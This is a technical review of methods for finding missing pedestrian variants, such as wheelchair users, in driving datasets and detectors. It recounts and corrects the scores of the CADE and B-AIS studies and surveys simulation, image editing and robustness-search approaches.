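For CADE, Barzamini and Rahimi examined 2,975 images from CityPersons, 23,892 from EuroCity Persons and 4,285 from Caltech. Their translator, an object detector they had trained on Visual Genome, labelled the objects in each image, and a program then looked for those labels among the topics they had mined for "pedestrian" and "car". They report that the three datasets lacked 48% of the pedestrian topics and 60% of the car topics. If the percentages refer to all the topics that remained after merging, the datasets lacked about 217 of 452 pedestrian topics and 552 of 920 car topics.

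The missing pedestrian topics include the branch on walking disabilities, which agrees with the other evidence on mobility aids. The missing car topics include racing cars, coupés, hatchbacks, exhausts and most makes, among them Mercedes-Benz. But EuroCity Persons comes from 31 cities in 12 European countries, and nearly 24,000 street photographs from those cities can't plausibly lack hatchbacks.

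The more likely explanation is the translator's vocabulary, because an object detector can return only the labels it learned in training. Visual Genome has 75,729 distinct object names, but the detector returned 81 kinds of object for CityPersons, 96 for Caltech and 116 for EuroCity Persons, with 141 different kinds across the three datasets. If it labels every Mercedes "car", the program finds no match for "Benz" even if the images show many of them. Barzamini and Rahimi acknowledge that the limited set of objects may have caused some of the missing topics. They say they reduced the risk by choosing a detector that performs well, but such a detector can still have too few labels.

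Many pedestrian topics could not be matched either. No object detector returns "ataxia", from the branch on walking disabilities, or "Brownian", from the branch on careless pedestrians, and both branches counted as missing. The second branch also has a cluster around "PERS" (Pedestrian Environment Review System), "arrest" and "walkability", which Barzamini and Rahimi interpreted as people walking in unexpected places. Other topics were too easy to match. The terms for the topic "traffic" include "road", "cars" and "lanes", so a single labelled car could be enough to count it as covered, without showing which kinds of pedestrian the dataset contains. The 48% therefore can't be used to estimate how much is missing from the three datasets.

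*Pedestrian Detection*, the 2009 paper that introduced Caltech, describes 250,000 frames filmed from a car in regular city traffic (CADE and B-AIS both wrongly describe the roads as rural). CADE used fewer than 2% of these frames. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the sample probably covers a larger share of the scenes than of the frames, but the unused frames could also easily include a rare pedestrian that the sample lacks.

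### The Wikipedia experiment

For B-AIS, Barzamini and Rahimi changed both the data and the method of comparison. They used WIT, which contains 11.5 million Wikipedia images with accompanying text in 108 languages. They took the 5,411,978 images with English captions, scored each caption's similarity to the concept, and kept the top quarter, which left 1,355,838 images. Because they kept a fixed fraction, this number doesn't show how many of the images contain a pedestrian.

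The experiment used text that people had already written, joining each image's caption to the attribution text on its Wikimedia page, instead of a translator model's output. It therefore tests the comparison and the flagging but not the translation, which was the weak point in CADE. It also can't show a gap in driving data, because its photographs illustrate Wikipedia articles.

They compared the texts using SBERT, a neural network that turns sentences into vectors. In an earlier trial on 1% of the images, SBERT and two alternatives gave nearly the same scores, and SBERT was much faster. For each topic, they then kept only the 0.01% of images with the highest similarity, which is about 136 of the 1,355,838 images. The image counts for the 15 pedestrian headings are all close to multiples of 136, so the cut seems to have applied to each term or sub-topic within a heading. For example, "Safety"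 has 136 images, and one of the two "road types" headings has 815, about six times as many.

With a cut of this kind, the search always returns something. If Wikipedia had no photograph of anybody in a costume, the search would still return the 136 captions nearest to "costume". The only sign of a missing variant is a low average similarity between the heading and the images returned. That average also depends on the heading's wording. A coherent heading such as "freeway, interstate, turnpike" resembles many captions, while a mixture such as "random, walker, jaywalking, magazine" resembles few, regardless of what the photographs show.

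Barzamini and Rahimi flagged a heading if its average similarity was below the average for the whole set, which was 0.47 for pedestrians and 0.40 for aircraft. This rule flags some headings unless all the scores are equal, so it can't show that a dataset is complete. It also can't show that a dataset is poor throughout, because if every similarity fell by 0.2, the threshold would fall by 0.2 too and the rule would flag the same headings. The rule ranks the variants within one dataset, so a tester can use it to decide what to collect first, but not to compare two datasets or approve one.

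Scoring the test required knowing which headings really were missing. The researchers considered it infeasible to look through the images, so a script searched the opening paragraph of each image's Wikipedia page for the terms under each heading. Headings whose terms appeared less often than average (0.153 for pedestrians and 0.211 for aircraft) counted as missing. Like the threshold, this reference is flawed because it will always count something as missing. It is also a weak guide to what the images show. An article on a city may include a photograph of the main square with a wheelchair user in it, but its opening paragraph is unlikely to mention one. Neither the test nor the reference uses the images, so the score measures how well two kinds of text about them agree.

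### Recounting the scores

The reported result for pedestrians is a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F2 of 95%, but the published averages don't support the recall. The table below lists the seven headings that either the test or the reference counts as missing, with walking disabilities for comparison.

| Heading | Average similarity (flagged below 0.47) | Term frequency (missing below 0.153) | B-AIS | Reference |
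|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costumes | 0.45 | 0.04 | Flagged | Missing |
| Challenges for automatic detection | 0.42 | 0.12 | Flagged | Missing |
| Car technology faults | 0.37 | 0.07 | Flagged | Missing |
| Careless pedestrians | 0.43 | 0.08 | Flagged | Missing |
| Children | 0.45 | 0.21 | Flagged | Covered |
| Road types (alley, footpath) | 0.52 | 0.15 | Not flagged | Missing |
| Campers | 0.52 | 0.14 | Not flagged | Missing |
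| Walking disabilities | 0.48 | 0.16 | Not flagged | Covered |

B-AIS flagged five headings, the reference has six, and four are on both lists. Precision is 4/5, or 80%, as reported. Recall is 4/6, or 67%, and F2 is 69%. Recall reaches 100% only if both "road types" and "campers" are dropped from the reference. Rounding could justify dropping "road types", because a printed 0.15 may stand for 0.154, but it can't justify dropping "campers", at 0.14. With only "road types" dropped, recall and F2 would both be 80%. The paper's text also contradicts itself on recall, since it says that the test found five of six missing topics, which would be 83%.

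For aircraft, the reported precision is 50%, the recall is 33% and the F2 is 45%. But that precision and recall give an F2 of 36%. Swapping the two gives 45%, which is probably how the error arose. The published averages give an even lower F2. B-AIS flagged two headings, "airline" and "flight". Five headings have averages clearly below the reference threshold of 0.211, and a sixth, "pilot", is printed as 0.21 and could be on either side. Only "airline" is on both lists, so recall is 20% and F2 is 23%, or 17% and 19% if "pilot" is below the threshold.

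A useful comparison is with a lazy tester who flags every heading without looking at any data.

| | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, as reported | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| Pedestrian, recounted | 80% | 67% | 69% |
| Pedestrian, every heading flagged | 40% | 100% | 77% |
| Aircraft, as reported | 50% | 33% | 45% |
| Aircraft, recounted with five missing | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| Aircraft, every heading flagged | 50% | 100% | 83% |

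The lazy tester gets a higher F2 on both concepts, because F2 rewards recall and a large share of the headings count as missing. Leaving "road types" out of the reference puts B-AIS ahead on pedestrians, with 80% against 71%. The lazy tester's lead is partly a defect of F2 on such short lists. A fairer test compares B-AIS with picking the same number of headings at random. B-AIS probably did better than that for pedestrians, where five random picks would find two of the six missing headings on average, and four or more only about 5% of the time. For aircraft, B-AIS found one of the five missing headings, the same as two random picks would find on average.

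Only two of the four correct pedestrian flags, costumes and careless pedestrians, are useful. The other two, "challenges for automatic detection" and "car technology faults", don't name a kind of pedestrian, so a developer can't collect photographs to fill those gaps. The careless pedestrians heading also includes the dubious clusters about random walks and reading.

Walking disabilities narrowly passed the threshold of 0.47, which is close to the plain average of the 15 headings. If each image counted equally, as the paper's description suggests, the average would be 0.48, and walking disabilities would be right at the threshold. Barzamini and Rahimi note that a tester may set a higher threshold for critical variants such as children or people with walking disabilities, although they used one threshold for all. A threshold of 0.50 would have flagged walking disabilities in this dataset.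 Because a change of 0.03 reverses the finding on wheelchair users, the tester should look at the photographs.

### How well do translators recognise rare things?

The Wikipedia experiment did not use a translator, so evidence on translators has to come from other work. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the web. CLIP gives images and phrases vectors in the same space, so a tester can compare a photograph directly with the word "wheelchair". Many captioning and detection models contain CLIP.

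The team used photographs that blind and low-vision people had taken of their belongings. These included common objects, such as keys, and what the team calls disability objects, such as guide canes and Braille displays. For each photograph, CLIP had to pick the right name from 20, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| | Disability objects | Other objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 points |
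| Object among other things | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 points |

Larger models and larger training sets raised accuracy for both groups of objects but did not close the gap. This may be because the captions in three large training collections mention disability objects 16 to 17 times less often than the others, after adjusting for the number of synonyms. A translator that learns from the web therefore has few examples of the objects a tester uses it to find.

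The weakness carries over to detectors built on CLIP. Massiceti and colleagues gave 180 photographs to OWL-ViT, which draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. In every photograph of the object, it found six of ten common objects but only three of ten disability objects. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the objects CLIP had found easiest and hardest. The confidence scores are stronger evidence, averaging 0.084 for correct boxes around common objects and 0.016 for those around disability objects. A tester who ignores boxes below 0.05 would keep a typical correct box around a set of keys but discard one around a guide cane.

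These were hand-held photographs of small household items. A wheelchair is larger than a Braille note-taker and probably more common in the model's training data, but in a driving image it may be far away, half hidden behind a parked car and only 30 pixels high.

Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP five example photographs of each object, which raised its accuracy on objects shown alone to 86.2% for disability objects and 88.3% for the others. When the objects appeared in clutter, the gap between the two groups remained at 14.6 points, and 40 photographs did no better than five. A street scene is closer to the cluttered condition.

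A tester can also train a dedicated translator, as Barzamini and Rahimi advise. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* describes an earlier project with 5,819 images that detects people and mobility aids separately, then pairs them by how close together they are. This avoids having to collect images of every combination of person and aid, but it will presumably pair a bystander with an empty wheelchair. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to tell types of wheelchair apart and tested them on 467 new photographs. The convolutional networks did well on clear images but worse under strong blur, which is a concern for a translator that has to work on distant pedestrians.

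Newer vision-language models can answer questions about an image in full sentences and are probably better translators than the 2022 models, but they introduce another kind of error. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 recent models to describe pictures of people, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that mentioned a disability. Mentioning the disability made the descriptions less faithful to the picture, with more speculation and storytelling. The audit didn't measure how often the models recognise a wheelchair, but it suggests that a tester who asks for a description of "the disabled pedestrian" may get details that the image doesn't support. It is safer to ask which objects each person is using.

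If a translator invents details, such as wheelchairs that aren't in the images, the tester can miss a real gap in the dataset. If it overlooks wheelchairs that are there, the tester reports a gap that doesn't exist and somebody collects images unnecessarily.

Missed images and false reports are both hard to avoid when a variant is rare. Suppose 10 of the 23,892 images in EuroCity Persons showed a wheelchair user, and a translator recognised 20% of them. It would report two on average, and none with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If it also wrongly reported a wheelchair user in one of every 1,000 other images, it would add about 24 false reports. A tester who only counted reports would conclude that the dataset has about 26 wheelchair users, but could find the two real ones in a few minutes by opening the 26 images.

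### People in the images without a box

A variant can also appear in the photographs but be missing from the labels. Annotators overlook some pedestrians, and if a pedestrian has no box, training usually treats that part of the image as background.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. They took 1,497 images with 896 labelled pedestrians and had annotators draw boxes around every human they could find. For each box, 11 people then said whether it contained a real human, and 11 said what the person was doing. The team multiplied the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing" to get the probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

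They found 228 pedestrians with no box and 156 whose box fitted badly (an IoU below 0.5). These counts include only pedestrians with a probability of at least 0.5 and a height of at least 25 pixels, outside the regions that KITTI marks as not to be evaluated. The original labels miss or misplace 18% of pedestrians if only clear cases under strict conditions count, and 49% if every visible pedestrian counts, however small.

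The corrected labels can exclude wheelchair users. Annotators can label a wheelchair user as "riding or driving a vehicle" or "sitting or lying down", and either choice lowers the probability that the person is a pedestrian. If all 11 annotators choose "human" but only one chooses "standing", the probability is 0.09, and the person does not count as a pedestrian. This fits KITTI, which has a separate class for people sitting. But a tester who needs wheelchair users has to ask for them explicitly, even in a carefully checked dataset.

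Software can find some of the missing boxes by running a detector and looking for predictions without a matching label. In one comparison with 330 missing or misplaced boxes, Penquitt and colleagues found that one detector's predictions covered 260 and another's covered 186. When tiny pedestrians were included, the predictions missed up to 66% of the errors. Because this search can't find people the detector misses, it is probably least effective for the unusual pedestrians a tester cares about most.

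These findings mean that an empty search can have several causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| What the dataset contains | Search of the labels | Translator | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image of the variant | Finds nothing | Finds nothing, unless it invents | Collect images |
| The variant, but no box around it | Finds nothing | May find it | Draw the boxes |
| The variant in a box marked "pedestrian" | Finds nothing | May find it | Add the attribute |

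A detector can learn from a wheelchair user whose box is labelled only "pedestrian", but without a wheelchair label the tester can't count wheelchair users or measure recall for them. Adding the label costs less than filming new streets, so a tester should check whether the dataset already contains wheelchair users without this label before asking for new data.

### A check on the method itself

A control would have avoided much of the uncertainty in CADE and B-AIS. Before searching a dataset, the tester can collect some photographs of each variant, shrink and blur them to match the size and sharpness of people in the driving images, and run the translator on them. If it describes 45 of 50 wheelchair users correctly, a search that finds none is evidence that the dataset lacks them. If it describes only five correctly, the tester should replace the translator or leave the variant off the report.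 In CADE, a control with 50 photographs of hatchbacks would have shown within minutes that the translator had no label for them. The tester can also add the control photographs to the dataset and check whether the complete procedure, including the threshold, finds the variant.

People should then look at the best matches for each variant. Penquitt and colleagues collected 11 answers per box on whether it contained a pedestrian, which took about 38 seconds of work in total. At that rate, checking 50 images for each of the 15 pedestrian headings would take about eight hours, and far less with a single reviewer per image. Most projects can spare that much time, and the check would have given B-AIS a reference answer based on the photographs.

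## What happens when the detector is shown images of each variant?

To look for model gaps, a tester supplies images of each variant and checks whether the detector finds the people in them.

The B-AIS procedure for models has four steps:

1. Take the description of a variant from the specification, such as "pedestrian in a wheelchair".
2. Obtain a set of images that show the variant.
3. Run the model on each image.
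4. Flag the variant if the model fails to recognise the concept in most of the images.

Running the detector and counting its misses is easy, but it is hard to get images that match the descriptions and to know the right answer for each image.

### Captions for 311 pictures

Barzamini and Rahimi tried the procedure on OFA ("one for all"), a general vision-language model from 2022. They used it to write captions, so it returned a sentence for each picture and no boxes. They chose OFA because its training data did not include WIT, the Wikipedia collection from their dataset experiment. OFA's training data may still have included some of the pictures in this test, which came from the open web.

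A script searched Google for each variant and saved the pictures it found, along with their captions and the first paragraph of the page each appeared on. SBERT, the network that had compared texts in the dataset experiment, scored how closely this text matched the heading, and the script dropped pictures with below-average scores. The researchers then removed a few irrelevant pictures by hand. The remaining 311 were spread very unevenly across the headings, with 50 for freeways and three for costumes. "Safety" and "challenges for automatic detection" had none, so the test covered 13 of the 15 headings.

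The majority rule requires a yes or no for each picture, which a caption doesn't give. Barzamini and Rahimi therefore used SBERT again to measure how similar OFA's captions were to the word "pedestrian" and to the terms under each heading. They flagged a heading if either score was below the average for all headings, which they give as 0.271 for "pedestrian" and 0.336 for the heading's own terms.

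To check the flags, two researchers from outside the project looked at every picture and gave a point to each one that contained a pedestrian. The table shows all 13 headings. The number of pictures with a pedestrian is calculated from the shares that Barzamini and Rahimi report.

| Heading | Pictures | With a pedestrian | Similarity to "pedestrian" | Similarity to heading | B-AIS | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
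| Transportation modes | 38 | 24 | 0.29 | 0.39 | Not flagged | Covered |
| Trains | 36 | 31 | 0.26 | 0.35 | Flagged | Missed |
| Road types (alley, footpath) | 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.36 | Not flagged | Missed |
| Accidents | 30 | 21 | 0.41 | 0.42 | Not flagged | Covered |
| Road types (freeway, turnpike) | 50 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | Not flagged | Covered |
| Racial protest | 21 | 21 | 0.26 | 0.36 | Flagged | Missed |
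| Costumes | 3 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.10 | Flagged | Missed |
| Walking disabilities | 22 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.31 | Flagged | Missed |
| Children | 19 | 18 | 0.28 | 0.31 | Flagged | Missed |
| Car technology faults | 10 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.35 | Flagged | Covered |
| Background | 26 | 24 | 0.26 | 0.45 | Flagged | Missed |
| Careless pedestrians | 11 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Flagged | Missed |
| Campers | 40 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | Flagged | Covered |

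B-AIS flagged nine headings, including seven of the eight that were missed according to the reference. This gives a precision of 78%, a recall of 88% and an F2 of 85%, as reported. For aircraft, B-AIS found five of the seven missed headings and wrongly flagged three others, which gives an F2 of 69%, slightly below the reported 72%.

### A reference that ignores the model

The "Reference" column doesn't depend on OFA's output. Barzamini and Rahimi counted a heading as missed by the model if the share of its pictures with a pedestrian was above the average of 0.844. The same eight headings would have counted as missed even for a model that captioned every picture perfectly.

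The reasoning was that captions should be more similar to "pedestrian" when more of the pictures contain one. That would justify looking for headings with many pedestrians and low similarity, but not counting every heading with many pedestrians as a failure. All 11 pictures of careless pedestrians contain a pedestrian, and OFA's captions for them had the second-highest similarity to "pedestrian" of any heading, yet the reference lists them as missed by the model.

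The F2 of 85% therefore doesn't measure how well B-AIS finds a model's weak variants. It also isn't a high score, because a tester could get 89% by flagging all 13 pedestrian headings, or 92% by flagging all ten aircraft headings, without running a model. Nine pedestrian headings picked at random would include at least seven of the eight "missed" ones about 12% of the time. Eight aircraft headings picked at random would include 5.6 of the seven "missed" ones on average, while B-AIS found five.

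The similarity scores are also a poor indicator of whether OFA detected a person. Across the 13 headings, the share of pictures with a pedestrian has almost no correlation (about −0.07) with the captions' similarity to "pedestrian". This may be because OFA's captions can describe people without using that word. For example, it captioned one picture under "trains" as "a group of people walking in front of train station" and one under "children" as "a group of people riding bikes down a street".

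This matters most for walking disabilities, which had the lowest similarity to "pedestrian" of all the headings, at 0.19. OFA may have missed the people in those 22 pictures, or it may have described them accurately with a caption like "a man in a wheelchair", which is probably less similar to "pedestrian" than "a man walking down the street" is. Reading the 22 captions would show which happened.

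The comparison with the heading's own terms tests for something a pedestrian detector doesn't have to do. A detector that draws a pedestrian box around a child is correct, even if it has no label for "child". Two of the nine flags, children and careless pedestrians, are based only on this comparison.

### When is "pedestrian" the right answer?

Barzamini and Rahimi expect the model to classify every variant as the main concept, although many of their headings don't name a kind of pedestrian. Of the 50 freeway pictures, 17 contained no pedestrian. Across all the headings, 64 of the 311 pictures had none, so a model that correctly found no pedestrian would be marked wrong on about a fifth of the test.

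This part is easy to fix, because the two outside researchers had already marked which pictures contained a pedestrian. A tester can run the variant test on the 247 that do and use the empty scenes to look for false positives. The test should also drop headings that don't name a kind of pedestrian. Only 95 of the 311 pictures belong to the five headings that clearly name one, and 40 of those 95 show campers.

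An image can contain a pedestrian without showing the variant being tested. Barzamini and Rahimi scored each image by how many of its heading's terms it showed. The averages ranged from 0.91 for children to 0.49 for careless pedestrians, whose terms include "random" and "magazine". If a search for careless pedestrians returns people strolling along a pavement, the detector will find them and the tester will wrongly conclude that it can detect jaywalkers.

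Whether a label counts as correct also depends on the labelling conventions. For OFA's people on bikes, "pedestrian" is correct only if the specification counts cyclists as pedestrians. A tester can accept a "rider" box on a wheelchair user if the car treats both "rider" and "pedestrian" as people.

Finally, an object detector has to locate the person correctly. Pictures from a search engine come with captions but no bounding boxes, so someone has to draw a box around each person before the tester can compute recall. If a picture contains only one pedestrian, a tester short on time could accept any box that covers the person. In a crowd of 20, a detector could find everybody except the wheelchair user and still pass a test that checks only whether the output contains "pedestrian".

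### Photographs of unusual pedestrians

Before B-AIS, Huang and Ramanan (2017) had collected web photographs for this purpose in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They searched Google and Baidu for phrases such as "pedestrian fall", "traffic violation" and "dangerous bike rider", and added some pictures from an existing dataset of human poses. They kept 951 images and drew the boxes by hand. The pictures show children running on the road, people tripping, motorcyclists doing dangerous manoeuvres, and people looking at their phones as they cross.

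Huang and Ramanan tested detectors on half of the unusual photographs. At 0.1 false positives per image, the best detector trained on the Caltech driving dataset missed 54.5% of the people. Their own network missed 58.8% when they trained it only on Caltech, although it would have ranked sixth of 68 on Caltech's leaderboard. After training on a mixture of synthetic images and the other half of the photographs, it missed 42.5%.

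The network thus missed most of these people despite ranking well on an ordinary benchmark. The reason is harder to establish. The photographs differ from Caltech's in their cameras and viewpoints as well as in the people they show, and Huang and Ramanan suspect that differences in the size and proportions of the boxes explain why their final detector did poorly on Caltech. The collection also has many more cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a detector trained to find pedestrians may have good reason to leave out. The miss rate covers the whole collection, so a reader can't tell whether the detectors had more trouble with people who had fallen over or with people on motorbikes.

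Web photographs have the advantage of being real, but a dedicated search found fewer than a thousand for all kinds of unusual behaviour combined. Photographers also tend to put an unusual subject in the middle of the frame, so the tester should shrink the photographs to match driving images, as when checking a translator.

### Simulated wheelchair users

A simulator can supply as many wheelchair users as the tester wants, at any distance. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) added wheelchair and cane users to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. They designed 28 wheelchairs and canes, attached them to CARLA's existing pedestrians, and adjusted how those pedestrians move, so that a blind person sweeps the cane from side to side. Forty simulated hours of travel through five towns produced 72,000 images with 224,951 pedestrians, of whom 18,803 used wheelchairs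 and 25,575 used canes.

The position of every pedestrian in the simulator is known, so the images take little work to label. CARLA did not supply outlines of individual people, so Zhang and colleagues computed them by locating each pixel in three dimensions and checking which person's box contained it. They also collected 383 real images, mostly from YouTube videos, showing 1,494 pedestrians, including 264 in wheelchairs and 209 with canes.

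They then tested Mask R-CNN, a detector that outlines each object, after training it on either COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, or Cityscapes. They computed average precision (AP) for each kind of person, ignoring the other kinds.

| Training data | Test images | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Simulated | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| COCO | Real | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
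| Cityscapes | Simulated | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| Cityscapes | Real | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |

AP can understate how well a detector finds a rare variant. Suppose a detector finds 80% of 1,000 walkers and 80% of 100 wheelchair users, and also draws 100 boxes on lamp posts. Counting those boxes as false positives for each group gives a precision of 800/900 (89%) for the walkers but 80/180 (44%) for the wheelchair users. The wheelchair users therefore get a lower AP, although the detector finds both groups equally often.

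Rarity can't explain the whole gap in the table. Cane users are about as rare as wheelchair users in both sets of images, yet the detector scores higher on cane users than on other pedestrians in every row. The wheelchair itself seems to be the problem. It hides part of the body, and Zhang and colleagues show cases in which models confuse wheelchairs with bicycles. AP also falls when an outline fits badly, so a low score doesn't mean the detector missed everyone in a wheelchair.

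The real images give the same order as the simulation, with wheelchair users last in all four rows, but the size of the gap differs. With COCO training, the AP for wheelchair users is 29% of the AP for other pedestrians in simulation and 46% in real images. A tester can use a simulation like this to decide which variants to worry about, but its percentages are not the rate at which a car will miss people.

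When Zhang and colleagues trained the COCO model further on simulated images only, its AP for wheelchair users rose from 8.9 to 31.3 on simulated tests but fell from 22.5 to 5.1 on real images. Training a detector until it passes a simulated test could therefore make it worse on the street.

Simulated wheelchairs also come from a catalogue of designs. When Zhang and colleagues tested a model in new towns, its AP for wheelchair users was 38.0 with mobility aids it had seen in training and 26.0 with aids it had not. New weather made hardly any difference. A tester with one wheelchair design in the simulator would learn only how the detector handles that design.

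Huang and Ramanan dealt with realism differently. They used the Unity game engine to render people in random poses, positions and light against 1,726 background images, and trained a classifier to tell these pictures from the real unusual photographs. They kept the synthetic pictures that fooled the classifier best. The detectors ranked in the same order on a test set of such pictures as on the real photographs. This is enough to choose between two detectors, but it doesn't show how often either one fails.

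### Edited photographs

Instead of building a scene, a tester can change a photograph of a real one. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, did this automatically for image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture and draw no boxes. The process runs as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (photograph, painting, sculpture).
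3. A filter discards changes that would alter the correct label.
4. An image generator edits the photograph to fit the new caption and leaves the rest as it was.
5. The classifier labels the original and the edited version, and the difference in accuracy measures its sensitivity to the change.

In one case, a classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed when the editor turned the huskies into schnauzers. The equivalent for pedestrians would be to edit a street photograph so that the person crossing is in a wheelchair. The light, distance and background would stay the same, so a failure on the edited version would suggest that the wheelchair was the cause. This is the metamorphic test from the testing guidelines, with a better tool for editing the image.

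Prabhu and colleagues edited 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell by between 4.2 and 8.0 percentage points on the edited images, depending on the classifier. To check that traces left by the generator weren't confusing the classifiers, the researchers also had the generator reproduce each photograph without any edit. Accuracy on these copies was within 0.4 points of accuracy on the originals. This check is a strong control against one kind of artefact, and any tester who uses generated images can easily repeat it.

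It doesn't cover edits that go wrong. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. Realism scored 4.2 out of 5, and success in making the requested change scored 3.7. In one failure, the editor replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture whose correct label was "space bar".

A 5% rate of wrong labels is large next to these drops. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was right on 80% of the original photographs. If 5% of the edited images no longer show the labelled object, wrong labels alone could lower its accuracy by up to 4 points, out of a total drop of 5.8. For ConvNext, the classifier with the smallest drop, they could account for all 4.2 points. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures rare enough not to matter much. They may be right, since a classifier can still give the original label to an image that no longer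 shows the object, but a tester should remove such images before computing any results.

Edits can also change more than the tester asked for. When Prabhu and colleagues asked for "lifeguard" in place of "woman", the generator made the person muscular and changed the apparent gender. "Athletes" in place of "people" changed the apparent race. An editor that puts a pedestrian into a wheelchair might also make the person older or move the scene to a hospital, and the tester would blame the wheelchair for a failure caused by the person's age or the setting.

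### Images built to order

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, wanted finer control than a caption gives. They showed that a text-to-image model asked for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background got the angle wrong, cropped the car or mixed up the colours. Their pipeline therefore uses a separate tool for each property. It cuts a car out of a photograph, repaints it, turns it to the requested angle, sets its size and position, and paints a street or a beach around it. These steps take about 50 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, so 16 images of each of 15 variants would take a little over three hours.

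The detector FCOS labelled a purple coupé on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 versions of the background. When Boreiko and colleagues turned the car another 10 degrees, FCOS recognised it in all 16. It also labelled a purple SUV on a beach as a bus all 16 times, but got it right 13 times when the car was larger in the picture.

They argue that the images aren't causing the errors, because these tend to be specific to one detector. If one model labels an object an aeroplane and another labels it a car in the same picture, the picture presumably contains a recognisable car. In their results, for example, Faster R-CNN got a sports car on a grey background wrong every time, while RetinaNet got it wrong only 4% of the time.

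This check is useful, but Boreiko and colleagues picked their examples partly because other detectors did better on them, so the examples can't show how common such disagreement is. In one of their cases, a black sports car on a blue background, all five detectors failed between 83% and 98% of the time, with answers that included a mouse, a kite and a giraffe. The five detectors may share a weakness, or the pictures may be bad, which a person can check by looking at them.

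Pedestrians would be harder to generate than cars, because a car is rigid, while a person who turns also moves arms and legs. Boreiko and colleagues expect their method to extend to objects that are well represented in the generators' training data. That is a serious restriction here, since web captions rarely mention disability objects, and a generator trained on few images of guide canes may draw a stick. The rarest variants would then get the worst pictures, and the tester would find failures where the pictures are least reliable. A tester in 2026 could replace the pipeline's generators with newer ones, but would still have to check the pictures of each variant separately.

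### Searching for the worst conditions

All of these methods change who or what is in the picture. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the scene the same and searched for the camera conditions under which a detector does worst. They tested models that combine pictures from several cameras around a car and place the objects they find on a map of the ground. They shifted the colours, slightly scaled and displaced the image, and added motion blur.

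The search uses only the detector's outputs. It treats the possible settings, such as hue, saturation and brightness for each camera, as one large region and tries the setting in the middle. It then divides the region into thirds, tries the middle of each part, and keeps dividing the parts that look most promising.

Counting misses would be a poor guide for this search, because the count stays the same until a box drifts far enough to lose its match. Wang and colleagues therefore add up distances:

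L = Σ min(dᵥ, τ), over all real objects v

Here dᵥ is the distance from object v to the nearest predicted box of the same class, and τ is the greatest distance that still counts as a match. If τ is 2 metres and a predicted pedestrian moves from 0.3 to 1.2 metres away from the real one, the number of matches doesn't change but L rises by 0.9, so L can guide the search towards a miss.

On five sample frames, one version of the PETR detector matched an average of 38.4 objects per frame. In 2,000 random tries at scaling and displacing the images, the worst result was 19.6 matches. The directed search reached 14.4 in the same number of tries. Its advantage was small for colour changes, with 23.2 matches against 24.4 for random search. Another standard search method found colours that lowered the figure to 19.8, but it took 55 minutes instead of about ten.

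In a benchmark of ten models, the search reduced BEVDet's mean average precision from 0.300 to zero with each of the three kinds of change, although BEVDet had been robust to random corruptions in earlier work. Other models kept much of their score. ORA3D, for example, fell from 0.359 to 0.276 under colour shifts. A score of zero could also come from an error in the set-up, so a tester who gets one should first check by running barely altered images through the same software.

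Because this method uses real images and existing labels, changes to colour and blur mostly don't introduce artefacts, as long as a person can still see the objects. Shifting the image can, because the labels stay at the old positions. If a camera has a focal length of 1,250 pixels and the tester shifts its picture by 100 pixels, an object 30 metres away appears 2.4 metres to the side. A detector that reports the object where the shifted picture shows it can be counted as missing it. The result matters to an engineer, since a car whose camera slipped like that would misjudge where objects are, but it isn't a failure to recognise anything.

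The search finds the worst case among thousands but doesn't measure how often it occurs. It also can't find a missing variant, since changing an image's colours can't turn a walking pedestrian into a wheelchair user. The search would work well as a second stage. Given a street scene in which the detector finds the wheelchair user, it could look for the light or blur that makes the detector miss that person but still detect everyone else.

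### Was it the variant or the picture?

The sources of test images fail in different places, so each needs its own check.

| Source of images | Realism | Where the right answer comes from | Cost | Check against artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs (Huang and Ramanan) | Real, but often centred and large | People draw the boxes | 951 images from a dedicated search | None for the photographs as a set |
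| Simulation (Zhang and colleagues) | Visibly artificial | The simulator | 28 mobility aids to design, then cheap | Same comparison on 383 real images |
| Edited photographs (Prabhu and colleagues) | 4.2 out of 5 | The original label, still plausible for 95% | Automatic, with several large models | Copies of the photographs without the edit |
| Generated images (Boreiko and colleagues) | Good shadows, some odd scenes | The tester's own instructions | About 50 seconds per image | Other detectors on the same images |
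| Search over conditions (Wang and colleagues) | Real scenes, altered | The original labels | Up to 2,500 runs per search | Limits on the size of the change |

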